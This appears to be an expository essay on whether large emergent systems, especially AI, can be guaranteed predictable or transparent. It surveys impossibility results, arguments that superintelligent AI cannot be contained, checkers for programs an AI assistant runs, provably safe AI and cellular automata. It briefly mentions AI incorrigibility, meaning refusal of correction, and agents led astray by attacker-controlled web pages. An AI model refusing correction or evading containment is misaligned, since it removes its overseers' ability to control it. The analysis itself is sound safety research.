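# Can Large Emergent Systems Be Guaranteed Predictable or Transparent?

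## The claim and the kinds of guarantee it denies

An emergent system is one whose overall behaviour arises from the interaction of many parts and is not evident from any part alone. Standard examples include ant colonies, markets, the weather and neural networks, which are the programs behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). A training procedure, not a person, sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour. Several writers, most of them concerned with AI safety, hold that no large emergent system can be guaranteed to be fully predictable or fully transparent.

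Full predictability is the ability to say in advance exactly what a system will do, for every input and at every time. Full transparency is the ability to inspect a system and obtain a complete, correct and humanly understandable account of why it does what it does. A guarantee is a statement about behaviour that is certain to hold if its stated assumptions hold. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, gives the example of a sorting program, which people accept because a proof shows that it puts every admissible list in order. A record of correctly sorted lists, however long, would not be a guarantee.

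Most of the support for the claim comes from results older than modern AI. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem), and Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. Two further ideas, computational irreducibility and chaos, come from the study of physical and simulated systems. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to learn its outcome than to run it, and chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones.

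### Versions of the claim

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than people, even if they know its final goals. He concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but adds in the same sentence that AI can still be made safer, because people can make some predictions about the systems they design. He compares the situation to physics, where people can usually predict the outcome of a process without tracking any particular atom. His claim rules out exact, step-by-step prediction but not statistical forecasts that beat chance.

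In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets its safety requirements in every possible scenario. These are separate demands. Someone who keeps a dog in a fenced yard can ensure that it stays out of the road without predicting where it will be at noon. Haider argues that five obstacles make complete control unattainable for superintelligent systems (those far more capable than people), especially ones that rewrite themselves. Some of these obstacles, such as incomputability, concern prediction. Others have little to do with prediction, including "indeterminacy", the difficulty of putting moral judgement into rules, and "incorrigibility", a system's failure to accept correction. Haider recommends giving up on perfect containment, accepting a small error rate and putting the effort into monitoring and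 risk management.

Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea of computational irreducibility, applied it to AI in an interview with Joe Walker, excerpted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*. He said that no list of principles will constrain AIs in the way people want, because irreducibility means that "There will always be an unexpected consequence". Another reason he gave, unrelated to computation, was that people and cultures disagree about what AIs should be like. He nevertheless proposed a framework of a couple of hundred principles from which people could choose, and one reader commented that this has the failing he had just condemned. Another reader objected that social science and engineering also deal with countless interacting variables, yet people in those fields still estimate which option has the better expected result.

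The claim about transparency has a different source, the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of spontaneous orders, which are organised systems with no organiser, such as markets. Neural networks seem to be orders of this sort because nobody planned their inner workings. A rational account of those workings may therefore never be complete, even though an engineer can measure every number inside. In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) makes a similar argument about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text, in the form of a proof by contradiction. If a complete set of human-readable rules described everything an LLM can do, those rules would amount to an expert system, an older kind of AI that follows explicit rules. Expert systems have proved weaker than LLMs, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists.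 This argument relies on the historical record of expert systems, which is empirical evidence and not a theorem.

Perhaps the most sweeping recent version of the claim appears in Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). He considers systems that are Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory) and that can also modify themselves without a fixed end. For these, he writes, verifiable safety "is not an engineering target deferred by current limitations". On his account, a designer can gain generality only by giving up certifiability, and vice versa. Even so, he treats practical safeguards as trades that give up some generality, speed or exactness, which leaves room for weaker guarantees.

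### Emergence, weak and strong

Philosophers use "emergence" for two ideas with very different consequences for prediction. David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes an earlier version of this idea from the philosopher C. D. Broad, who held in 1925 that even complete knowledge of the parts, alone or in other combinations, would not let anyone deduce the characteristic properties of the whole.

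In weak emergence, the milder kind, the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and is surprising only because it is difficult to work out. *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse, 2025) describes this barrier as practical and, in principle, temporary. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls it an "innocent form of emergence" and finds it in chaos theory, artificial life and connectionist models, the family that includes neural networks. Bedau uses the term more narrowly than Lohse, for properties that one can derive from the facts about the parts, but only by simulating the system.

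Lohse's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of agent start at random positions on a grid, and each moves only if too many of its neighbours, say more than 70%, belong to the other type. The agents still sort themselves into homogeneous neighbourhoods. There is no short way to derive this pattern from such a mild preference, so the way to find it is to run the model. Bedau doubts that the result of such a run counts as a prediction. Lohse replies that Bedau's standard would disqualify much of what scientists call prediction, and that a computer can simulate the moves long before real residents make them. The dispute matters for the general claim because anyone who doesn't count simulation as prediction will find unpredictable systems nearly everywhere.

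The relevant kind of emergence for neural networks is weak emergence. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, definitions that imply impossibility, such as strong emergence, do not apply to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Anyone who has the numbers that define a network and an input can compute the output by running the network. The claim must therefore rest on the difficulty of covering all inputs at once, getting an answer without running the network, or finding an explanation that a person can follow, rather than on a mystery in how the parts relate to the whole.

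The word "scaled" adds three things to this. First, it brings in a newer sense of emergence, in which abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as a model's size, computing power and training data grow. CSET separates this sense from the older one, and researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are. Second, scale affects how hard a system is to check. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that proving a system safe becomes exponentially harder as its capability increases. Third, a design that can grow without limit is an endless family of systems rather than a single one, and theorems about computation describe families of this sort.

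### Four settings of a guarantee

Any guarantee has four parameters: which systems it covers, which inputs it covers, how exact it is, and what resources the checker has. A lift's safety certificate, for example, covers one lift or every lift of one model, for loads up to a stated weight. It guarantees that the cabin will not fall, but not exactly when it will reach the fourth floor. It relies on an inspector who had a certain amount of time and access to the machinery. An impossibility result also fixes all four parameters, though often implicitly.

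The inspector also illustrates three desirable properties of a checker. She is sound if she never passes a dangerous lift, and complete if she passes every safe one. Her method is tractable if it finishes in a feasible time. If she refused every lift, she would be sound and quick but incomplete, because she would reject the safe ones too. Passing every lift would make her complete and quick but unsound. Testing every combination of load, position and wear might be sound and complete, but it would take too long to be tractable.

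Agarwal claims that, for AI systems in general, a checker can have any two of the three virtues but never all three. The result assumes that the class of systems is rich enough and that the property being checked concerns an input domain that no finite set of tests can settle.

In a toy example, each system has a hidden threshold θ between 0 and 1. Given a number x in the same range, it outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system is acceptable if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, that is, if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is acceptable and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for x between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that never queries x in that interval gets the same outputs from both. If the checker is sound, it must refuse both systems, so it wrongly refuses the acceptable one.

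Agarwal also quantifies the loss. With n queries, some gap between neighbouring queries is at least 1/(n+1) wide. If the line between acceptable and unacceptable runs through the middle of that gap, a sound checker refuses every acceptable system in a stretch at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide. Nine evenly spaced queries, from 0.1 to 0.9, leave a stretch 0.05 wide, which here includes practically all the acceptable systems. With 999 queries, the bound falls to 0.0005. More testing reduces the loss in the toy case but doesn't remove it, and Agarwal argues that in large networks the number of regions to test grows far faster than any feasible number of queries.

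The result in this example depends on what the checker may look at as well as how long it may look. The checker may only ask for outputs. If it could read θ directly from the code, it could settle the question immediately. Agarwal also distinguishes between kinds of system. Rice's theorem applies only to Turing-complete designs, and language models in use are not strictly Turing-complete because they have a fixed limit on input length and finite numerical precision. For them, Agarwal relies on a weaker obstacle, NP-hardness, which means roughly that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

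### The earlier results

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collect more than forty results that bear on AI and sort them by mechanism. Deduction covers limits on what anyone can prove or compute, and induction covers limits on what anyone can learn from finite experience. The remaining headings are indistinguishability (different causes produce the same data), trade-offs (no option is best on every count) and intractability (the answer exists but takes too much computation to find). A column records whether each result has a proof. The entries below are the ones that matter most for predictability and transparency.

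| Result | What it denies | Mechanism | Status according to Brcic and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability (Turing) | A procedure that tells, for every program, whether it stops | Deduction | Proved |
| Rice's theorem | A procedure that decides a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every program | Deduction | Proved |
| Unprovability (Gödel) | A consistent formal system that proves every truth of arithmetic | Deduction | Proved |
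| No Free Lunch theorems | A learning method that beats the others across all possible problems | Induction | Proved |
| Uncontainability | Recognising in advance that a superintelligence intends harm | Deduction | Proved |
| Unverifiability | Complete verification of proofs, software and intelligent agents | Deduction | Proved |
| Unpredictability of superhuman AI | Precise and consistent prediction of specific actions | Induction | Not rigorous; the definition of "superhuman" is in question |
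| Unexplainability | An explanation both fully accurate and comprehensible | Deduction | Not proved; assumes that an explanation is a proof |
| Uncontrollability of AI | Safe human control over a superior intelligence | Deduction | Not rigorous; holds under degenerate conditions |

The mathematical theorems in the upper rows carry no qualification. Only two of the entries about advanced AI are marked simply "proved". According to the survey, both are corollaries of Rice's theorem, so their strength and scope come from that theorem. Computational irreducibility and chaos have no row, but they enter the debate elsewhere, for instance in Yampolskiy's earlier paper, which cites Wolfram on programs and Cristopher Moore on physical systems that can be mapped onto a Turing machine.

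### The argument in premises

Put together, the materials give an argument of this shape:

1. Large emergent systems can carry out arbitrary computation, or they amplify tiny differences in their starting state, or both.
2. Earlier results show that no method predicts all systems with these capacities.
3. Therefore no such system can carry a guarantee of full predictability or full transparency.

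Premise 2 covers only prediction, so the part of the conclusion about transparency needs a further premise. The usual one equates explanation with proof, a step Brcic and Yampolskiy point out in the literature on unexplainability. If a full explanation of a decision has to be a proof, the limits on proof are also limits on explanation. Someone who means something looser by "explanation", such as an account good enough to find and repair a fault, need not accept this premise.

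Between the premises and the conclusion lie four inferences, and each of them moves one or more of the settings.

The argument moves from "no method works for all systems" to "no guarantee exists for this one". Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that must answer correctly for every program, and it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such a proof is possible for one fixed, finite structure at one instant. But he argues that a general system changes, so a useful certificate would have to cover everything the system might become, which is again the whole class of systems.

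The claim also moves from exact to approximate prediction. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld in which computationally irreducible processes become predictable after coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that keeps only large-scale features. Brcic and Yampolskiy then ask, "short of perfection, how much predictability is sufficient?" No theorem can settle that, because the answer depends on how much harm a small error can do.

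The halting problem concerns machines with no limit on time or memory, but every real machine is limited in both. Gumbau Mezquita attributes to Melo and colleagues (2025) the view that restricting AI to finite configurations that always halt removes the undecidability. He cites Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem against this view. The theorem, which is again about a whole class, shows that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, points out that a time limit makes every rule about a program's behaviour checkable, but a checker that is always right must take nearly the whole limit on some programs, so a finite problem may still be infeasible to solve.

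The last step is from the worst case to the typical case. A worst-case guarantee covers every allowed input, including those an adversary picks, while a statistical guarantee covers how often something happens when inputs come from a stated source. A single counterexample refutes a worst-case guarantee, even if it is a program nobody would write by accident. Pérez-Acle therefore warns that his theorems neither give a probability of harm nor show that AI agents in use fail. A defender of the claim can answer that a capable system, or a person attacking it, may search for such counterexamples. Brcic and Yampolskiy do treat safety as a search for worst-case guarantees against an ideal adversary.

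## A gatekeeper that must approve any program

AI assistants can complete tasks by writing and running small programs. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that must decide from each program's code whether to let it run. The gatekeeper can read every line and run test copies for as long as it needs. Unlike the checker in Agarwal's toy example, which saw only outputs, this gatekeeper has nothing hidden from it, so any obstacle must lie in the computation itself.

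The programs are written in a language that can express any computation, and they have no limit on time or memory. Pérez-Acle sets three rules and treats each as a separate problem. The safety rule forbids one operation, which he pictures as opening a safe. The confidentiality rule applies to a program that receives a secret, either 0 or 1. The program must publish the same values in the same order for both secrets, though it may take longer for one than the other. The response rule requires a program to answer every request eventually.

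### The halting problem

All the impossibility results for these rules go back to the halting problem, which has a short proof. Suppose a procedure H always finishes and correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. A programmer can then write a program D that takes the code of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own code as input. If p would stop, D enters an endless loop; otherwise, D stops at once.

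When D runs on its own code, it loops forever if H classifies the run as one that stops, and it stops if H classifies the run as endless. H is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can classify every program correctly.

For any proposed H, the proof constructs a program D on which H fails. Some other procedure may classify D correctly, so the proof does not produce a program whose behaviour nobody can understand.

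Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no general method can confirm that a program never stops. If one existed, running it alongside the program would solve the halting problem, because one of the two would always finish.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends this result to questions about behaviour in general. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. According to the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. Being longer than a hundred lines is not a semantic property, and anyone can check it by counting. *Rice's Theorem*, an introductory article on the Alignment Forum, concludes that no fully general procedure can check code for bugs.

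The proof uses programs that run another program M until it stops and then open the safe, which is forbidden. M runs internally, where it cannot touch the safe, so the combined program is safe to approve exactly when M never stops. A procedure that could tell safe programs from unsafe ones could also determine, for every M, whether M stops, and no procedure can do that.

The same argument works for every other non-trivial semantic property. Suppose a program runs forever without doing anything visible. Because the property is non-trivial, either this silent program has it and some program q lacks it, or the reverse. We can then build a program that runs M silently and, if M stops, behaves like q. If M never stops, the new program behaves like the silent one, so deciding whether it has the property would decide whether M stops.

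### A safe program that nobody can certify

M can be a natural piece of mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since the eighteenth century, holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes (for example, 8 = 3 + 5). Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on, looks for two primes that add up to each number, and opens the safe if it finds a number without such a pair. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

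Testing does not help much. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program passes any test that stops before reaching that number. Pérez-Acle ran tests of ten to a million steps, and the program passed them all. The longest test covered every even number up to 2,000,004. The tests did catch a control program that opens the safe when it finds a square of at least one million, which it did at step 1,001.

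The Goldbach program also shows that a program can be transparent without being predictable. It is short, and a reader can understand every line, but no one knows whether it will open the safe. But no one has shown that the conjecture is unprovable, and if a mathematician proved it, the gatekeeper could approve the program.

### What a certificate can establish

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for approvals and one for refusals. Every decision must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that can be checked mechanically. For a program that opens the safe, the certificate can be the number of steps the program takes to open it, and the check is to run the program for that many steps. The check must finish, but the search for a certificate may go on forever.

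| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same values whatever the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, for a limited number of steps and requests | Yes | Yes, but the check may take about the whole time limit |

The first row follows from the puzzle construction. A safety certificate for the program "solve this puzzle, then open the safe" would show that the puzzle has no solution, and no system of certificates can show this for every unsolvable puzzle.

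For confidentiality, neither compliance nor a leak can always be certified, and Pérez-Acle uses a different program to show each. The first program publishes its secret only after solving the puzzle, so it is compliant exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The second publishes 0 immediately if its secret is 0, but only after solving the puzzle if its secret is 1. If the puzzle has a solution, the second program publishes a single 0 whether the secret is 0 or 1, and the delay doesn't count as a leak. If the puzzle has no solution, the program publishes 0 when the secret is 0 and nothing when it is 1, which reveals the secret. A certificate of the leak would therefore also show that the puzzle has no solution.

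The response rule has a similar pair of programs. The first searches for a solution to the puzzle before it answers anyone, so it breaks the rule exactly when there is no solution. The second spends n steps on the puzzle when it receives its nth request, then answers if the puzzle is still unsolved and loops forever otherwise. It answers every request exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

Pérez-Acle also proves a general criterion for rules about visible behaviour. Certificates can cover a whole category of programs exactly when a finite record of behaviour is enough to show that a program belongs to it, nothing the program does later can change that, and a machine can list the records that count. "Opened the safe" meets this test, but "has never opened the safe" doesn't, because the program may open it at the next step. He therefore advises rule writers to require a visible action, such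 as publishing a signed statement before acting. Such a rule is easier to certify than a prohibition but weaker, since a program can publish the statement and then open the safe.

### How much a rulebook leaves out

The first row of the table shows that a sound rulebook cannot approve every safe program. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one that it misses. The program q searches for a certificate by which the rulebook approves q itself, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, q would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program, which a sound rulebook never does. The search therefore never succeeds and q never opens the safe, so q is a safe program that the rulebook does not approve.

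The code of q contains the rulebook's own checking program plus a fixed amount of extra code. A rulebook whose checking program takes n bits therefore omits a safe program of n bits plus a constant. When Pérez-Acle built q for four simple sound checkers, which were 64 to 409 characters long, the fixed part was 938 to 949 characters. So q is about the same size as the rulebook only when the rulebook is large. None of the checkers approved its own q, and none of the four q programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

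Adding q to the list of approved programs gives a new sound rulebook, but that rulebook omits another safe program, and the same happens after every such addition. The argument that q is safe is still a proof, so anyone who accepts that the original rulebook is sound can conclude that q is safe to run.

### What a time limit buys

Real systems usually stop a program after a fixed time. If the limit is T steps, the gatekeeper can determine whether a program obeys the safety rule by running a test copy for T steps. Checking confidentiality takes two such runs, one for each secret, and checking the response rule takes one run for each of a fixed number of requests.

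No infallible checker can do much better, because for any checker there is a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, with the limit T, and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "safe", the program opens the safe, and if it is "unsafe", the program does nothing. Either verdict is wrong if it leaves the program enough time to act, so a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole limit on this program. Here "nearly the whole limit" means up to a constant factor on a standard model of a computer, and the result assumes that programs can refer to their own code and run other programs efficiently. The adversarial program is short because it consists of a fixed core plus the number T, which takes about 20 bits for a limit of a million steps.

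Pérez-Acle tested this on eight checkers with eight limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit took T + 1 steps and was right every time, including on all 40 programs in a harmless comparison set. Each of the other seven was wrong about its own adversary at every limit. These included a checker that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, one that flipped a coin and one that refused every program.

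Limited memory has much the same effect. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states. If it hasn't opened the safe after 2^m steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. The question is therefore decidable, meaning some procedure always stops with the right answer. But a checker that is right about all such programs needs on the order of 2^m steps in the worst case, which is more than 10^30 for only 100 bits of memory.

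In practice, this means an infallible check before execution can't always be faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation. Faster checks exist, but they must sometimes give a wrong answer or none.

### The admission theorem

So far the gatekeeper has had to sort every program correctly. In practice it may only have to admit certain programs, such as those a customer has paid to run, and reject every forbidden one. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem gives the conditions under which this is possible.

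Call the permitted programs P and the obligatory ones O, where every obligatory program is also permitted. The gatekeeper admits some set of programs A, and it does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. Permitted programs outside O may be in A or outside it. If the gatekeeper must always reach a verdict, it can work if and only if some decidable set A lies between O and P. If it may never reach a verdict on some programs, a confirmable set is enough. A set is confirmable when some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, though it may run forever on one.

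Both directions of the proof are short. Given a suitable A, the gatekeeper runs the procedure for A and admits the programs that the procedure accepts. Conversely, the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form a suitable A, and the gatekeeper's method is the procedure for it. The theorem applies only to gatekeepers that admit programs as submitted. It places no limit on a gatekeeper that rewrites a program or blocks an operation during the run.

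For example, let O consist of all programs with exactly two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. There are infinitely many of these programs, they are easy to recognize from their code, and they obey all three rules. The gatekeeper can let A be the same set and never make a mistake. For the safety rule alone, it could also admit every program whose code contains no instruction to open the safe.

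Whether such a gatekeeper is possible depends on how large O is. If every permitted program is obligatory, A must equal P and the earlier impossibility result applies. Making some programs optional doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each program comes in two versions, one marked "mandatory" and one marked "optional". Half of the permitted programs are now optional, but the mandatory half still contains a copy of every permitted program, so the problem is as hard as before. Letting the gatekeeper make random choices doesn't help either, as long as it must never admit a forbidden program.

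Several systems already use this kind of gatekeeper. The Linux kernel checks small extension programs, known as eBPF programs, and admits only those it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that the gatekeeper can check. Both approaches refuse some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this loss for very crude lists on tiny machines, where exact sorting is also possible. A list of machines without any forbidden operation included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a list of machines that publish nothing included 35.3% and 10.9%, respectively. A better list would exclude fewer safe machines, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find one.

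### Random programs and hostile ones

To measure how often an ordinary program causes trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each for between 4 and 4,096 steps. To know the right answer independently of the test, he labelled a program only if it stopped, returned to an earlier state, or contained no forbidden instruction, since any of these settles its behaviour permanently. He left the unresolved programs out of the error counts.

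Only 1.6% of the random programs were unsafe, and these typically opened the safe between the second and sixth steps. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24 instructions. For these longer programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

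Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial, not typical" because programs that defeat a test are rare among random ones, but anyone who knows the test can write one. To defeat the safety test, the program doesn't even need to refer to itself. One such program counts down from a number d and opens the safe at step 2d + 3. A countdown from 2,047 therefore opens it at step 4,097, one step after the longest test ends.

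Confidentiality fits the description less well. Tests of 64 steps or more wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length, and longer tests did not reduce this share. Pérez-Acle examined the 5,434 programs that the 4,096-step test wrongly refused, none of which had been designed to mislead it. All of them published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test ended.

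The figures provide little evidence about programs that an AI assistant would write because, as Pérez-Acle points out, a different population of programs would give different rates. Leaving out unresolved programs may also make the test look better than it is, since late violations are more likely in programs that are difficult to classify.

### All programs and one program

Rice's theorem implies only that every checking procedure fails on some program, and that program may differ from one procedure to the next. The general claim requires a single program on which every method fails, so the theorem does not extend the claim from all systems to any particular one.

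*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes this objection to a paper that used the puzzle construction to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have formally verified software as complicated as an operating system.

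*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, an essay that is otherwise pessimistic about AI safety, illustrates the point with calculators. No algorithm can recognise every program that behaves like a calculator, because some program will first work on a puzzle and then behave like a calculator if it finds a solution. Reliable calculators still exist because their makers only had to choose one design they could check, much as the gatekeeper in the admission theorem chooses a manageable set.

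A stronger result does concern individual programs. Gumbau Mezquita argues from Gödel's theorem that, for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there are safe AI systems that the formal system cannot prove safe. Here too, the program is chosen after the formal system. Pérez-Acle's q is likewise chosen after its rulebook, which cannot prove q safe, but a short argument from outside the rulebook shows that it is. So the result does not identify any program whose safety no acceptable proof could establish.

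For a machine with finite memory and a fixed input, this gap closes in principle, because a record of every state up to the first repetition proves what the machine will ever do. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a proposal for controlling advanced AI, concludes that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is true if no proof of any length exists. But failing to find a short proof doesn't show that the property can be violated, because the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down.

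### Who owes the proof

*Taming the Fire of Intelligence* accepts the calculator argument but replies that predictability is not automatic, so the burden of proof falls on AI researchers. To guarantee that a system is safe, they would at least have to show that it never uses arbitrary programs in its work.

The first half of this reply is right about anyone who offers a guarantee. Nobody would certify a lift just because no theorem rules out its being safe. The second half is too demanding. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, can carry out any computation, and much of its behaviour is unpredictable. But if it has no operation for opening the safe, it will certainly never open it.

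The burden of proof also depends on the claim. One reader of the essay said he had long ago given up on guarantees of safety and thought most people in the field had too. Someone who claims only that a system is probably safe needs evidence, but not a proof. Rice's theorem alone is not enough to show that no guarantee is possible for a particular system, which requires an argument about that system.

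*Provably safe systems* accepts the burden and proposes that people run advanced AI only as code that carries a proof of its safety. An AI could find the proof, however long and obscure, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The people in charge would need to understand only the safety requirements and a checker of perhaps a few hundred lines.

Proofs of this kind are becoming easier to obtain. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that success rates for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. AI was less successful at writing formally verified code, with success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These successes concern particular programs with written requirements, so they don't conflict with Rice's theorem, but they depend on someone having written the right requirements. CSER likewise warns that a program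 whose consequences are predictable in principle may still surprise people in practice.

### One program, endless inputs

Restricting attention to one program removes only some of the difficulty, because a single program may face infinitely many inputs. The interpreter, for example, is one fixed program, but its inputs are themselves programs. If the interpreter had access to the safe, the gatekeeper would have to solve the original problem for every program to know which inputs would make the interpreter open it.

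Knowing that a program always finishes is not enough either. Pérez-Acle describes a program that takes a number n, works on a puzzle for n steps, and outputs 1 if it has found a solution by then and 0 otherwise. Every run ends promptly, but the program outputs 0 on all inputs exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so no general method can determine whether a program of this kind always outputs 0.

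Neither complication matters much for a calculator, because its inputs are sequences of a few keys and arithmetic determines the right result for each. An AI agent that reads web pages and runs code it finds there can receive whatever input an attacker chooses to put on those pages. A proof that it behaves well "in every relevant situation" also needs a definition of the relevant situations, and few people would claim to have one. Narrower guarantees are easier to state. If the agent has no means of reaching the safe, a proof of this covers every web page it could read.

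## Cellular automata: simple rules with no general shortcut

Pérez-Acle built most of the programs that defeat his gatekeeper specifically to defeat it, and random programs seldom fooled a long test. But in *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that the difficulty is common in systems that nobody designed to be difficult. His main examples are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change colour at the same moment according to one local rule.

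### The 256 elementary rules

The simplest automata have a single row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of colours, and a rule gives the next colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. A rule's number is its eight outputs read as a binary number.

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
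|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 110, for example, a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if its right neighbour is black. Drawing each new row beneath the last gives a picture of the automaton's history.

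Wolfram sorts the rules into four classes by how these pictures look. Class 1 rules reach a steady state from any starting row, and class 2 rules produce periodic or nested patterns. Class 3 rules produce patterns that seem random. In class 4, which includes Rule 110, localized structures move across a regular background and interact in complicated ways. Israeli and Goldenfeld described this sorting as somewhat subjective in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, but they knew of no universally accepted alternative.

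### Computational irreducibility

A formula gives an idealized planet's position at any future date without tracing the orbit in between. Some automata allow a similar shortcut. For others, Wolfram writes, the only way to predict the behaviour is to go through "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". He calls such systems computationally irreducible. Even someone who knew the rule and the colour of every starting cell would still have to do this computation to work out the consequences.

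The idea grew out of Wolfram's long and largely unsuccessful search for a way to compute the colour of any chosen cell in the pattern that Rule 30 produces. He did find some small shortcuts, which he calls superficial. For instance, a short calculation shows whether a cell lies outside the pattern's central triangle and is therefore white.

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation. Wolfram argues informally that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system. Such a system can emulate any other, including its own predictor, so a predictor that always finished sooner would have to finish sooner than itself. According to *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023), a rigorous version of this argument follows by diagonalization, the technique used to prove the halting problem undecidable.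 Like the results about the gatekeeper, this one rules out only a general method, so a particular starting row may still have a shortcut.

The problem is clearest for questions about the distant future. Wolfram ran one automaton from several starting patterns to see whether they would die out. One died out after 1,017 steps, but two others were 339,028 and 390,023 cells wide after 10 million steps and still growing. Running them for longer might show whether they die out, but no number of steps is sure to be enough in every case.

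The wider claim, that irreducibility is common, rests on Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is universal, even from simple starting conditions. The principle is a conjecture. Researchers have proved universality for only a few automata, and Rule 110 was the only elementary rule for which Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof of undecidability. Wolfram also extends the principle from automata to nature, which is a further conjecture. Anyone who argues that large emergent systems in general can carry out arbitrary computation must therefore either assume the conjecture or prove the claim separately for the system in question.

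### A shortcut through Rule 90

Rule 90 has a drastic shortcut, even though it produces a random-looking pattern from a random starting row and *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives it as an example of class 3. As the table shows, a cell's next colour is the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which means it is black if exactly one of them is black and white otherwise.

Write a(x) for the starting colour of the cell at position x, and ⊕ for exclusive-or. After one step, the cell at x has the colour a(x − 1) ⊕ a(x + 1). After two steps, it has the colour

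[a(x − 2) ⊕ a(x)] ⊕ [a(x) ⊕ a(x + 2)] = a(x − 2) ⊕ a(x + 2),

because a(x) occurs twice and cancels out. Two steps therefore amount to one step of the same rule with neighbours two places away. Doing this double step twice gives neighbours four places away, and so on. After 2^k steps, the colour is

a(x − 2^k) ⊕ a(x + 2^k).

With k = 20, this replaces 1,048,576 steps with a single comparison of two starting cells. Other numbers of steps take a few more jumps. One million, for example, is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps are enough. The colour of a cell after a million steps is then the exclusive-or of 128 starting cells.

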